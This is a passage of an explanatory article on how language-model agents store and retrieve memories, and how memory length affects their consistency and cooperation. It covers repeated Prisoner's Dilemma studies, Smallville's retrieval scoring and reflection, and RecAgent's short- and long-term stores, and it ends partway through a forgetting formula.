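# Short-term and long-term memory in language-model agents and the consistency of their social behaviour

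## What an agent remembers, and what it means to behave consistently

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decide what to do next. The program describes a situation to the model in text, the model produces a reply, and the program carries out the reply as an action, such as sending a message to another agent, making a move in a game, or walking to the shop in a simulated town. Then the situation changes and the program calls the model again. Researchers use such agents to simulate how people live and interact, and the same agents usually meet many times. How they treat each other depends a good deal on what they remember of earlier meetings.

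Ordinary use of a language model does not change its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to text. A call to the model is therefore connected to an earlier one only if the program includes something from the earlier call in the new one. An agent's memory is text that the program has saved and inserts into the prompt. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes the agent's action as a function of its current observation, the task, and a "memory signal" drawn from a larger store, for example as snippets of text or as a summary. The store may be enormous, but only the part that reaches the prompt can affect what the agent does, and the prompt has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once when it produces its next output.

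Besides text, Hu and colleagues describe memory in the form of altered parameters and saved internal states of the model. But text has a great advantage for experiments because a researcher can lengthen, cut or rewrite it and observe the effect on behaviour.

### Four ways to give an agent a past

Suppose an agent plays Rosa, a generous, plain-spoken retired gardener who is meeting her neighbour Emil for the tenth time. At their first meeting Emil lent her a ladder. At the fourth he borrowed her hedge trimmer, at the fifth he brought it back broken and denied breaking it, and at the seventh he apologised and paid for the repair. At the eighth and ninth they made small talk about the weather. Now Emil asks to borrow her saw.

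With a recent window of two meetings, the prompt contains only talk about the weather. Rosa will answer Emil as a generous woman would answer a pleasant near-stranger, and he will probably get the saw. The prompt doesn't grow as meetings accumulate, but neither a grudge nor gratitude for the ladder can last once the meetings behind it have left the window.

The designer could instead put all nine transcripts into the prompt, in order. This omits nothing, but the prompt grows with every meeting until it no longer fits the context window, and the model has to infer from the transcripts that the seventh meeting settled the quarrel of the fifth. Emil's denial also stays in the prompt, word for word, for as long as the simulation runs.

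Retrieval keeps the nine transcripts in a store outside the prompt and selects a few of them, usually by a score that might reward similarity to the present situation, recency or importance. Generative Agents uses this approach in its simulation of a small town called Smallville, where a program searches each inhabitant's complete record for a few relevant memories. For Rosa, a request for a saw resembles the loan of the ladder, the loan of the trimmer and the return of the broken trimmer. If the program takes only the best three matches, it may leave out the apology, and Rosa then refuses the saw over something Emil has long since put right, even though the apology is still in her record.

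Summary memory replaces the transcripts with short texts, which the model usually writes itself after each meeting, such as "Emil borrows tools. He broke the trimmer but later paid for it." These summaries are compact and easy to use, but they are already interpretations. If the summary after the fifth meeting had been "Emil is dishonest" and the transcript was gone, every later summary would have started from that judgement. In a related step called reflection, the agent writes general conclusions from its memories ("Emil makes good on his mistakes in the end") and stores them, so later prompts can include these conclusions alongside the events.

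These designs differ mainly in where they lose information. Hu and colleagues divide a memory system's work into formation (what the program writes down), evolution (how it merges, corrects or discards what it has stored) and retrieval (what it takes out for the present decision). A summary loses detail at formation. A recent window discards the oldest events regardless of their content. A retrieval system can store everything but still fail to retrieve what the decision needs. Supplying the full history loses nothing, but the model must then select what is relevant itself. Systems often combine several of these designs, for instance by using a recent window for the last few events and retrieval for older ones.

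### "Short-term" and "long-term"

The terms "short-term memory" and "long-term memory" do not have stable meanings. *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) takes the trial, one complete run at a task, as its basic unit, and defines agent memory in the narrow sense as only what happened earlier in the same trial. Hu and colleagues likewise connect short-term memory with events inside a task and long-term memory with what carries over between tasks, but they add that the same store can do both jobs, and they judge the old division insufficient for current systems. Psychologists and game theorists also use short-term or "working" memory to mean the handful of items a person can hold in mind.

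The definitions classify even fairly simple cases differently. If each conversation between Rosa and Emil counts as a trial, yesterday's chat about the weather is already in long-term memory. If the whole simulation is one trial, the ladder from months ago is still in short-term memory.

From here on, short-term memory means a window of the last few events or rounds, with older ones dropped. Long-term memory means any arrangement that lets older events keep affecting behaviour, whether through the full history, retrieval or summaries. The difference is a matter of degree, because a window of eighty rounds in a game of a hundred is not short. For games, the useful measure is memory length, the number of past rounds or encounters an agent is shown.

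### Three kinds of consistency, and cooperation

"Consistent" is just as ambiguous. One meaning is persona consistency, where the agent keeps to the character description its designer gave it. Rosa should still be generous and plain-spoken at the hundredth meeting. An example of persona drift would be Rosa gradually turning into a polite assistant who never contradicts anyone.

Response consistency means reacting in the same way to the same situation. If Emil asks for the saw on Monday and again on Thursday, with nothing changed in between, an agent that agrees once and refuses once is inconsistent, even if both answers suit the persona. Language models can do this because programs commonly pick the models' words partly at random. Memory makes the idea harder to apply. If Emil broke the saw on Tuesday, a refusal on Thursday is reasonable, so the past has to count as part of the situation.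 But the more of the past an agent has in its prompt, the less often two situations will be the same, so an experimenter who wants to measure response consistency must decide which differences in history should matter.

Group stability is a property of a population. A neighbourhood of agents may settle on a custom, such as returning tools before dark, and keep it for hundreds of rounds even while individual members waver. A group can also be unstable when every member follows a fixed rule, because agents reacting to one another can cycle through the same behaviours without settling (an example follows below).

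None of these is the same as cooperation. An agent that refuses every request from every neighbour is completely consistent. If it has a selfish persona, it is also in character, and a group of such agents is stable. An agent that cooperates or not depending on how others have treated it may look changeable from the outside, even though it follows one rule throughout. A change in memory may therefore make agents more consistent and less cooperative, and experiments that measure only one of the two cannot show how the other changed.

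### The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat

Most research on memory and cooperation uses a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The standard two-player version is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from an experiment with students reported in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your partner's.

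| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If your partner cooperates, defecting earns you 3 points instead of 2; if your partner defects, it earns you 1 instead of 0. The same is true for your partner, so if you both follow your own interest, you each get 1 point when you could have had 2. The general definition requires only that the temptation to defect (here 3) exceed the reward for mutual cooperation (2), which must exceed the punishment for mutual defection (1), which must exceed the payoff of a lone cooperator (0). Authors usually also require that mutual cooperation earn the pair more than taking turns exploiting each other, as it does here (4 points per round against 3).

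Players have no selfish reason to cooperate if the game is played only once. Repetition changes this because each player can respond to what the other did before. The best-known strategy for doing so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Game theorists classify strategies by how many past rounds a player must remember. "Always defect" and "always cooperate" are memory-0 strategies, tit-for-tat is memory-1, and a memory-*n* strategy bases each decision on the last *n* rounds.

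### Why memory should help

The folk theorem, which game theorists had long before anyone ran these games with language models, describes what repetition makes possible. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) sets out a version for games that go on indefinitely. If the players care enough about the future, any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the others could force that player down to can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone. The threat of retaliation supports this equilibrium. Everyone plays their part until somebody deviates, and from then on the others punish the deviator.

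Suppose a point in the next round is worth δ points now, with δ between 0 and 1. Under the payoffs in the table, two players who cooperate forever each receive 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + ..., which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 at once and then at best 1 in every later round, because the partner never cooperates again, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more. This calculation depends on memory, because a partner who could not remember the defection would not know there was anything to punish.

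The folk theorem is weaker support for optimism than it may seem, because the reasoning that shows cooperation can be stable also shows that many other outcomes can be. Permanent mutual defection, for example, is always an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Fudenberg and Maskin note that if both players know in advance which round is the last, defection throughout is the only equilibrium. Players have nothing to lose by defecting in the last round, hence nothing to lose in the one before, and so on back to the start. *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* proves that the theorem holds even when players have only finite memory, again provided they are sufficiently patient.

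Other researchers study which strategies would spread in a population where successful ones are copied, and in this work longer memory has mostly seemed beneficial. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017) point out in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* that tit-for-tat, which responds only to the partner's last move, copes badly with accidents. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake in round 10. In round 11 the partner copies the defection, while the player who slipped copies the partner's earlier cooperation. In round 12 they swap, and they keep alternating until another mistake breaks the pattern. A stricter rule called Grim does worse, because it never cooperates again after a defection, even an accidental one.

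Hilbe and colleagues looked for strategies that keep cooperating with each other, recover from errors and still punish defectors. They found a single family that meets these conditions, which they call all-or-none. An all-or-none player cooperates only if both players made the same move as each other in each of the last *k* rounds. With *k* = 1, a mistaken defection in round 10 makes both players defect in round 11. Because those moves match, both cooperate again in round 12. With *k* = 2, the punishment lasts two rounds. More memory helps because the longer punishment deters defection even where cooperation brings little. In a simplified dilemma where cooperating has a cost to the player and gives the partner a benefit, the strategy is stable if the benefit is at least twice the cost for a memory of one round, 1.5 times for two, and about 1.33 times for three.

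In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) simulated competition between strategies with one, two or three rounds of memory and also found more cooperation with longer memory. The gain was much smaller when players only counted their partner's cooperative moves and ignored their timing. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) reports that long memories should help cooperation evolve in small groups, because players can target punishment better, but that defection stayed more common in large groups even when memory could also evolve.

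### Why more memory can hurt

Longer memory did not always help cooperation in the simulations that Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel (2012) report in *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*. Players on a network played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours and learned about others from their own games and their neighbours' experience. Cooperation did not last when memory was too short. It could take over most of the population when memory covered around 5 to 10 periods, but longer memory was detrimental. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Mengel, Horvath and Kovářík (2010) describe the population as a mixture of altruists, defectors and conditional cooperators, and stress that the result needs local interaction, reputation and limited memory together. It would be rash to assume that the range of 5 to 10 periods applies in any other setting.

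The length of a player's memory cannot fully explain such results. Players with long memories can get trapped in punishment, but so can tit-for-tat and Grim, which remember only one round, and all-or-none players with longer memories escape it. Much depends on how a player responds to an old defection it still remembers, and finding that out requires looking at how actual players behave.

Ma and colleagues controlled how much history 368 students at Beijing Normal University could use when playing each other. Because people remember things whether or not an experimenter wants them to, the experimenters put the students into groups of eight and matched each with a random, anonymous member of the group in every round. Nobody could tell whom they were facing, so the only history they could use was the on-screen record of the choices both players had made in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 encounters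 with each other. Since any given pair met about once in seven rounds, two remembered encounters reached back about fourteen rounds. The experimenters told participants that the game would stop at random after 150 to 200 rounds, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

Cooperation began at about 50% under all five conditions. It fell to about 10% among students who saw no history. Among those who saw one to four past encounters, it dipped, recovered and finally passed 50%. Over the second half of the game, students who saw two encounters cooperated most, at about 60%, which was significantly more than those who saw zero or four. The paper reports no significant difference between two encounters and one or three, so the evidence that two is better than four is stronger than the evidence that two is the exact optimum.

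Between 70 and 80% of the students were conditional cooperators, who cooperated when the partner had mostly cooperated with them. A longer record of the partner's choices affected these players in two opposite ways. A record of only cooperation reassured them, and the longer it was, the less often they defected opportunistically. But past defections weighed more than past cooperation. Ma and colleagues express this in a formula for the chance that one conditional cooperator cooperates with another, (*c*/*L*)^(*αL*) × (1 − *σ*^*L*), where *L* is the memory length, *c* is the number of times the partner cooperated within it, and *α* and *σ* are constants of roughly 0.1 and 0.3. If the partner has cooperated exactly half the time, the first factor, which represents resentment of past defections, falls from about 0.87 at two encounters to 0.76 at four. The second, which represents reassurance,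 rises only from 0.91 to 0.99 because it cannot exceed 1, so the overall chance of cooperation falls. Ma and colleagues chose the two constants to fit the cooperation rates that the model then reproduces, so the good match is not strong evidence for this particular formula, but the students' choices themselves showed that bad memories weighed more than good ones.

Glynatsi and colleagues calculated how strongly a player who counts the partner's moves must react to defection to keep cooperation stable. In their simplified dilemma, the required reaction depends only on the proportion of defections in memory, so one defection in two moves calls for the same response as two in four. But the students reacted more harshly to two in four. Longer memory can help players if they give each remembered defection proportionally less weight as memory grows, and harm them otherwise.

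Ma and colleagues also found signs of the punishment trap. Students who saw only one past encounter, in which both players defected, went back to cooperating significantly more often than students who saw two, three or four defections in a row. At every memory length, pairs tended to settle into steady cooperation or steady defection and seldom left either. Steady defection is as consistent as steady cooperation, in the sense of a stable response to a stable situation.

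A language-model agent has neither a strategy specified by a theorist nor the temperament of a student in an experiment, so researchers have to test how it reacts to a long record of old defections. In one such test, *The Memory Curse* (2026), remembering two rounds sharply raised cooperation in most models, while longer histories lowered it.

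## Smallville: a complete record searched for a few relevant memories

Memory is easy to control in a repeated game, because each round is a pair of moves and the history is a list of those pairs. Life in a town doesn't leave such a tidy record. Someone who works in a café notices hundreds of small things in a day, and perhaps two of them matter when a neighbour walks in. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) used Smallville to tackle the problem of picking out the relevant memories, and many later memory designs for language-model agents build on theirs.

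Smallville is a small game world in the style of The Sims, with houses, a café, a bar, shops and a college. Its 25 inhabitants were agents that all ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT. Park and colleagues wrote one paragraph about each agent's occupation, character and relationships. John Lin, for instance, runs a pharmacy, loves his family and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The program split each paragraph into phrases and stored them as the agent's first memories, so its persona was part of the same record as everything that happened to it later.

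Earlier language-model agents mostly worked from a description and the current situation, with no record of their own past. Park and colleagues wanted their agents' behaviour to still look believable after two days of meetings, errands and gossip. They compare the agents to animated Disney characters, which can seem alive even though viewers know they are not.

### The memory stream

At each time step, the program gives an agent a description of what is happening within its visual range and stores each observation as a sentence in the agent's memory stream, which keeps every entry. Each entry contains the sentence and the times when the program created it and last retrieved it. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, might collect entries about setting out the pastries, a customer revising for a chemistry test and an empty refrigerator.

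Park and colleagues considered two simpler ways to use this record. One was to show the model all of it, but in 2023 it did not fit into the context window, and they expected that it would distract the model even if it did. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026) note in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* that context windows now reach one or two million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but that models tend to lose information in the middle of a long text, and that rereading the whole history at every turn is slow and expensive.

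The other option was to summarise everything. Park and colleagues show the problem with an example in which Isabella is asked what she is passionate about these days. When the model worked from a summary of all her experiences, she talked about collaborations, projects and keeping the café clean and organised, which almost anyone in her job could have said. When it worked from a few memories selected for the question, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as her Valentine's Day party.

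That is a single example, but a later experiment measured a similar effect. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, had a model extract facts from long histories, either knowing the question or building a general-purpose memory without it. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the general-purpose memory lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points on three sets of questions. The tests concern facts rather than social behaviour, but they support the suspicion that a summary written in advance will omit things that turn out to matter.

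### How the program scores a memory

Whenever an agent has to act, the program gives every memory in its stream a score made of three parts.

*Recency* starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. It falls to about 0.89 after a day without retrieval and about 0.43 after a week.

*Importance* is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the program stores a memory. The prompt gives brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1, and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model rated cleaning a room at 2 and asking out a crush at 8.

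*Relevance* measures how closely a memory relates to the present situation. A language model converts the memory and a short description of the situation (the query) into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The program treats the two lists as vectors **m** and **q** and calculates their cosine similarity, (**m** · **q**) / (|**m**| |**q**|), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

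The three parts have different ranges, so the program rescales each one across the stored memories with min-max scaling:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The final score is a weighted sum of the scaled values:

score = α_recency × recency + α_importance × importance + α_relevance × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1, so a score can range from 0 to 3. The program then puts the top-ranked memories that fit the context window into the prompt.

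Suppose Rosa has only three memories of Emil when he asks to borrow her saw. The raw values in the table below are invented, and each arrow points to the scaled value.

| Memory | Last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil returned the trimmer broken and denied breaking it | 7 days ago | 0.431 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.80 → 1 | 2.00 |
| Emil apologised and paid for the repair | 3 days ago | 0.697 → 0.58 | 6 → 0.67 | 0.55 → 0.50 | 1.75 |
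| Emil chatted about the weather | 1 day ago | 0.887 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.30 → 0 | 1.00 |

If the prompt included only the most recent event, Rosa would see just the weather. The memory of the trimmer is the oldest of the three, but it scores highest because it is the most important and the most relevant. Rosa will probably lend the saw if the prompt has room for a second memory, because she then also sees the apology. With room for only one, the apology is left out and the offence appears unresolved.

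The formula measures recency from when the program last *retrieved* a memory, so each retrieval makes the next one more likely. Suppose the prompt has room for only one memory, and Emil asks again the next day. The broken trimmer is now the most recent of the three memories, and its score rises to 3.00. The apology, which the program passed over, is now the least recent, and its score falls to 1.17. The gap between their scores grows from 0.25 to 1.83, though Emil has only asked again. Park and colleagues did not test for this effect, which should be weaker in Smallville because its prompts held more than one memory.

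The scaling also makes these values relative. The memory the program retrieved longest ago gets a recency of 0, even if that was this morning, so a gap of a few hours can change the score as much as a gap of several weeks would in an older store. Equal weights therefore don't guarantee that the three parts will influence a particular decision equally.

### Reflection and planning

Retrieval finds individual events, but some questions can only be answered by drawing a conclusion from several of them. Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a student agent, which of his acquaintances he would choose to spend an hour with. Working from observations alone, he chose the one he ran into most often, his dormitory neighbour Wolfgang, although they only ever met in passing. A better answer was Maria, who spends long hours on research, as Klaus does. To choose her, the agent has to infer from many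 separate entries that they both care about research.

Reflection draws such inferences. The program adds up the importance scores of the latest events and starts a reflection when the sum exceeds 150, which takes about 75 events rated 2 or 19 events rated 8. Agents reflected two or three times per game day. The program shows the model the agent's 100 most recent memories and asks for the three most salient high-level questions those memories could answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about. It uses each question to retrieve relevant memories from the whole stream. Then it asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the memories that support it, and stores the insights in the stream with pointers to those memories.

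The agent then scores each reflection like any other memory when choosing what to put in the prompt. Later reflections can build on earlier ones, so the agent develops a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract conclusions above them. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria. A researcher can follow the pointers from a conclusion back to its evidence, but a mistaken conclusion can also become evidence for the next one. Some later systems also let reflection rewrite the agent's stored identity.

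*Remembering More, Risking More*, a 2026 study of safety risks in agents with memory, examined the Smallville design among other systems. In the study's retrieval logs, the search mostly returned verbatim observations, so reflections reached the prompt less often.

Planning is meant to keep an agent's behaviour consistent over a day. When Park and colleagues asked the model what Klaus should do at a given moment, its answers had him eating lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one, though each answer was sensible for the time of day. To prevent this, the program has the model draft the day in five to eight broad blocks, divide the blocks into hours and then divide the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. It stores the plans in the memory stream alongside observations and reflections, so the search can return plans too.

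Agents can abandon a plan in response to events. When John Lin sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the program searches John's memories with one query about his relationship with Eddy and another about what Eddy is doing. It summarises the results and prompts the model to decide whether John should react. If the two start talking, the program gives the model a summary of what each remembers about the other, along with the conversation so far. Smallville thus combines the full text of the current conversation with older memories, which the program retrieves and the model summarises before the agent speaks.

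### Testing the components

To test whether these components mattered, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of a two-day simulation. They wrote 25 questions, five each about self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to unexpected events and reflection. To answer some questions, an agent had to remember a good deal of its past (who is running for mayor?), while others required hardly any memory (what would you do if your breakfast were burning?).

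Five versions of each agent answered the questions. One had the full architecture, and three were ablations with access to only some or none of the memory stream. For the fifth, a crowdworker watched a replay of the agent's life, read its memories and answered in its voice. One hundred evaluators each watched a replay of one agent, with access to its memory stream, and ranked the five answers by believability for one randomly chosen question of each type. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking game players. A higher rating means that a version tends to be ranked above the others.

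| Version | Observations | Plans | Reflections | Believability rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full architecture | yes | yes | yes | 29.89 |
| No reflection | yes | yes | no | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | yes | no | no | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworker | – | – | – | 22.95 |
| Nothing from the memory stream | no | no | no | 21.21 |

All differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents with no memory. Park and colleagues present the crowdworkers as a check on basic competence, not as the best that people can do. They also report a gap of eight standard deviations between the top and bottom versions. Those standard deviations measure TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate, so the figure is not comparable with an effect size based on how much people differ.

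The agents' answers show what observations and reflections contributed. The animator Abigail Chen denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv Patel when she lacked her observations, but described his enthusiasm for poetry and art when she had them. Maria could not think of a birthday present for Wolfgang without reflections, despite their many conversations, but with them she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition.

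This is good evidence that an agent gives more believable answers about its life when it can consult a record of that life, but much weaker evidence for Smallville's method of searching the record. Each ablation removed one or more whole components, and every version that kept any memory used retrieval. Park and colleagues never compared retrieval with a recent window, or a recent window with the full history, and they did not test the retrieval score with one of its three parts missing. A later system, RecAgent, did remove its short-term and long-term stores one at a time. No version of the Smallville agents had reflections without plans, so the 3-point gain from reflection might have been different in an agent that didn't plan.

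Another limitation is that every version answered from memories that the full architecture had accumulated. Park and colleagues chose this design because separate simulations would have diverged and become hard to compare. They argue that it probably understates the differences between versions, since a weaker agent would have lived through a different two days. That seems plausible, but the interviews still tested only how well an agent could talk about a past it had been given, not whether an agent with a poorer memory would have treated its neighbours less consistently over those two days.

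### Two days in the town

Park and colleagues also examined what the 25 agents did as a group. At the start, only Sam Moore knew he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café. After two game days, the researchers asked every agent about both. They searched the memory stream for the conversation behind each positive answer and found that no agent had made its answer up. Eight agents (32%), including Sam, knew about his candidacy, and 13 (52%), including Isabella, knew about the party.

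The agents also became better acquainted. The researchers counted a relationship whenever two agents knew of each other, which is a low bar. The number of relationships rose from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs (0.167) to about 222 (0.74). Of 453 answers about other agents, six (1.3%) were hallucinated.

The party depended on memory at several points. Isabella had to keep inviting people, and the guests had to remember the invitation and act on it at the right hour. Isabella spent the afternoon of 13 February decorating with Maria's help. Maria, whose description included a crush on Klaus, invited him to the party with her. Of the 12 agents who had heard about the party from others, five turned up.

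Three of the seven who stayed away cited other commitments, such as an upcoming art show. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to come. An invitation in the memory stream affects an agent's day only if it is in the prompt when the model writes or revises the agent's plan. It may have been missing from the prompt for those four, but Park and colleagues did not trace the cause.

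No one had scripted the gossip or the date, so the run shows that retrieval can support a chain of social events lasting two simulated days. It is less clear whether the chain needed this kind of memory, because Park and colleagues did not run the town with any other kind. The simulation took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars, so it was hard to repeat.

### Missed memories, embellished memories and lunch at the bar

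Some errors occurred because the search missed a relevant fact in the agent's memory stream. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy, but when asked about the election, he said he hadn't been following it closely. Tom Moreno knew he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but he wasn't sure there was a party. The search had returned his plan for the conversation without his memory of hearing about the party.

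Other errors were embellishments. Isabella correctly recalled that Sam was running for office, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, though they had never discussed this. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*, apparently drawing on the language model's knowledge of the eighteenth-century economist of the same name. Agents seldom invented whole experiences; more often they admitted that they didn't remember, or added a false detail to something true.

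More experience also made some choices worse. Many agents initially had lunch at the café. As they moved around they learned of more places, including a bar that Park and colleagues had intended for evening gatherings, and some began to have lunch there. A larger memory gave the model more options to choose from, and it didn't always choose the most typical one. (Some other odd behaviour, such as entering shops after closing time, had more to do with rules that nobody had told the agents.)

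The agents' personas also changed, but more slowly. The agents were too polite, which Park and colleagues attribute to instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests helpfully. Other agents suggested many additions to Isabella's party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she rarely refused. Over time she adopted their interests, and when asked about English literature she said she was very interested in it. Her persona drifted even though she had a complete record of her past. That record still contained her original description, along with a growing number of conversations about other agents' interests.

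In *Cohesive Conversations*, Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024) analysed 290 dialogues from a published one-day run of the simulation and found the same kind of drift across the whole town. Agents picked up each other's phrases, and by the end of the day all of them were "collaborating" with somebody. False information also spread. Jennifer told John that she wasn't interested in politics, and John later told another agent that she was running for mayor. Once such a claim enters the listener's memory stream, the search can return it as readily as a true one.

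Chu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each dialogue from 1 to 10 for consistency with earlier ones, and counted scores below 8 as errors. The error rate for consistency was 37% over the whole day and 55% in the last tenth of the dialogues. The error rate for factual accuracy was 25% over the whole day and 31% in the last tenth. Two human annotators gave the last tenth an average consistency score of 5.0, compared with 7.4 from GPT-4.

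They then regenerated those late dialogues with GPT-3.5, using a procedure that checks each new line against past dialogues and rewrites it if necessary. Leaving the agents' memories out of the prompt reduced factual errors from 28% to 18% and consistency errors from 45% to 36%. The last tenth contains only about 29 dialogues, so each difference comes down to about three dialogues. The prompts also still included earlier dialogues between the same two agents, and the checking procedure still had access to the rest. The result may show only that memories full of repetition and error can be worse than none when the agent has another way to stay consistent with its past.

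### What later designers kept and changed

Sheverev and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most retrieval-based memory systems still use Smallville's scoring, and that almost all later work has refined or replaced one of its components. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), for example, agents who host and attend social events still retrieve a small set of memories by a weighted score, and a language model rates the importance of each memory.

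One later system has expanded relevance, and another has left it out so far. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of travel in a city, keeps recency and importance but matches memories to the situation by keywords, by meaning, or by place and time. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of a library for agent simulations, keeps the 0.995 decay and the min-max scaling but does not yet implement relevance. Its agents also store only their latest 200 entries by default, so they can search only recent memories and eventually lose the record of an old quarrel, however important it was.

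LangChain's *Time-Weighted Retriever*, a component of a popular programming library, ranks memories by similarity and recency but not importance. Like Smallville, it measures recency from the last access, so frequently accessed items stay "fresh", according to its documentation. The self-reinforcing grudge in Rosa's example could arise there too.

Smallville's importance score doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones, and the prompt puts a break-up and a college acceptance at the same end of the scale. People may not weigh good and bad events equally; the students in Ma and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma reacted more strongly to past defection than to past cooperation. An exercise in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds a fourth term to the retrieval score for emotional charge and multiplies it by 1.5 for negative memories, so negative memories tend to outrank positive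 ones, which tend to outrank neutral ones. Such a term might well make agents slower to forgive in a social dilemma.

The score also cannot show that a later memory has replaced an earlier one. Rosa's program scores the denial and the apology as separate events. Recency helps only a little, because some old facts are still needed. Li and Li keep the complete archive, as Smallville does, but have a model identify facts that later ones have replaced and hide them unless the question is about the past. GPT-5.6-Luna answered 94% of questions about updated knowledge correctly with this system, and 60% when the replaced facts were not hidden.

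Some researchers have dropped retrieval where the record is short enough to fit in the prompt. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), by the same first author, built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and put each person's whole transcript into the prompt. The agents matched 69% of their person's answers to a large social survey. The people themselves repeated 81% of their answers two weeks later, which gives the agents a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary by GPT-4o lowered this to 0.83, and removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered it to 0.79. Summarising lost little accuracy here, but an interview of about 6,500 words is a fixed description of one person, whereas the record in Smallville kept growing and contained other agents' mistakes.

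The contribution of the three-part score itself is still hard to measure. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) points out that researchers usually test such systems as a whole, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of what a system keeps from the effect of what it retrieves. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapted the score for coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, with different weights and a faster decay, and compared it directly with removing the oldest material first, which is close to a recent window. Over eight tasks, the two methods did not differ significantly in how often the agents repeated an earlier action, but the score required 285 additional calls to rate importance. Eight tasks are too few to establish that the methods are equally good, and coding agents do not need to remember how their neighbours have treated them.

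## RecAgent: removing the short-term or the long-term store

The Smallville interviews could not separate the effect of recent events from that of older ones. Later in 2023, Wang, Zhang and colleagues simulated the users of a film website in *RecAgent*, which keeps recent and older events in separate stores. They tested what happened when they removed one of the stores.

In each round an agent can open the website, go on social media or do nothing. On the website it browses recommended films, searches for others, watches some and records how it felt about them. On social media it chats with one friend or posts to all of them, so agents can hear about a film from each other as well as from the website. Each agent has a profile with an age, an occupation, a personality and a taste in films. According to the project's code page, *YuLan-Rec*, the first version had 25 agents. The second version,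 released in September 2023, added the memory described below and simulations of up to 1,000 agents. The default model is GPT-3.5, so the results come from a model now several generations old.

### From observation to long-term memory

RecAgent's memory follows a theory of human memory that the psychologists Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin proposed in 1968, in which information passes from sensory memory into short-term memory and sometimes on into long-term memory. For example, when an agent named David Smith, a 25-year-old photographer, watches the drama *The Neon Bible*, the raw observation includes a paragraph of plot. In sensory memory, the language model compresses each observation, guided by the agent's profile, and rates its importance. The compressed version then enters the short-term store.

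Suppose David then watches another drama about faith and family, and a friend tells him about a third. When a new observation resembles one already in the short-term store, the program counts it as a repetition and strengthens the stored memory. After *K* repetitions (a number the designer sets), the memory moves to the long-term store. The model also writes an insight based on the memory and the observations that strengthened it, perhaps that David is drawn to stories about religious families.

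This rule makes sense for tastes, which show through repetition, but less for personal relationships, where a single event can matter for years. Emil apologised to Rosa only once, so under RecAgent's rule his apology might never reach her long-term store, while his remarks about the weather might get there easily.

*RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea but protects events that happen only once. It keeps every exchange between a user and an assistant in a searchable raw store, and the language model writes summaries and facts only when a new exchange has enough similar predecessors. For casual conversation, Dai and colleagues recommend requiring five earlier exchanges with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. An exchange with fewer matches stays in the raw store, where a search can still find it. Removing the raw store reduced accuracy on questions about past conversations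 from 81.1% to 51.9%. The questions tested factual recall, but the drop suggests that a system that keeps only what recurs will lose a great deal.

In RecAgent, reaching the long-term store does not make a memory permanent. The agent reflects on its long-term memories, much as in Smallville, and the program forgets some of them at random. Importance and recency, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, determine the probability:

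probability of forgetting = 1 − (importance + recency)/2 × max(*x*^*β*, *δ*)

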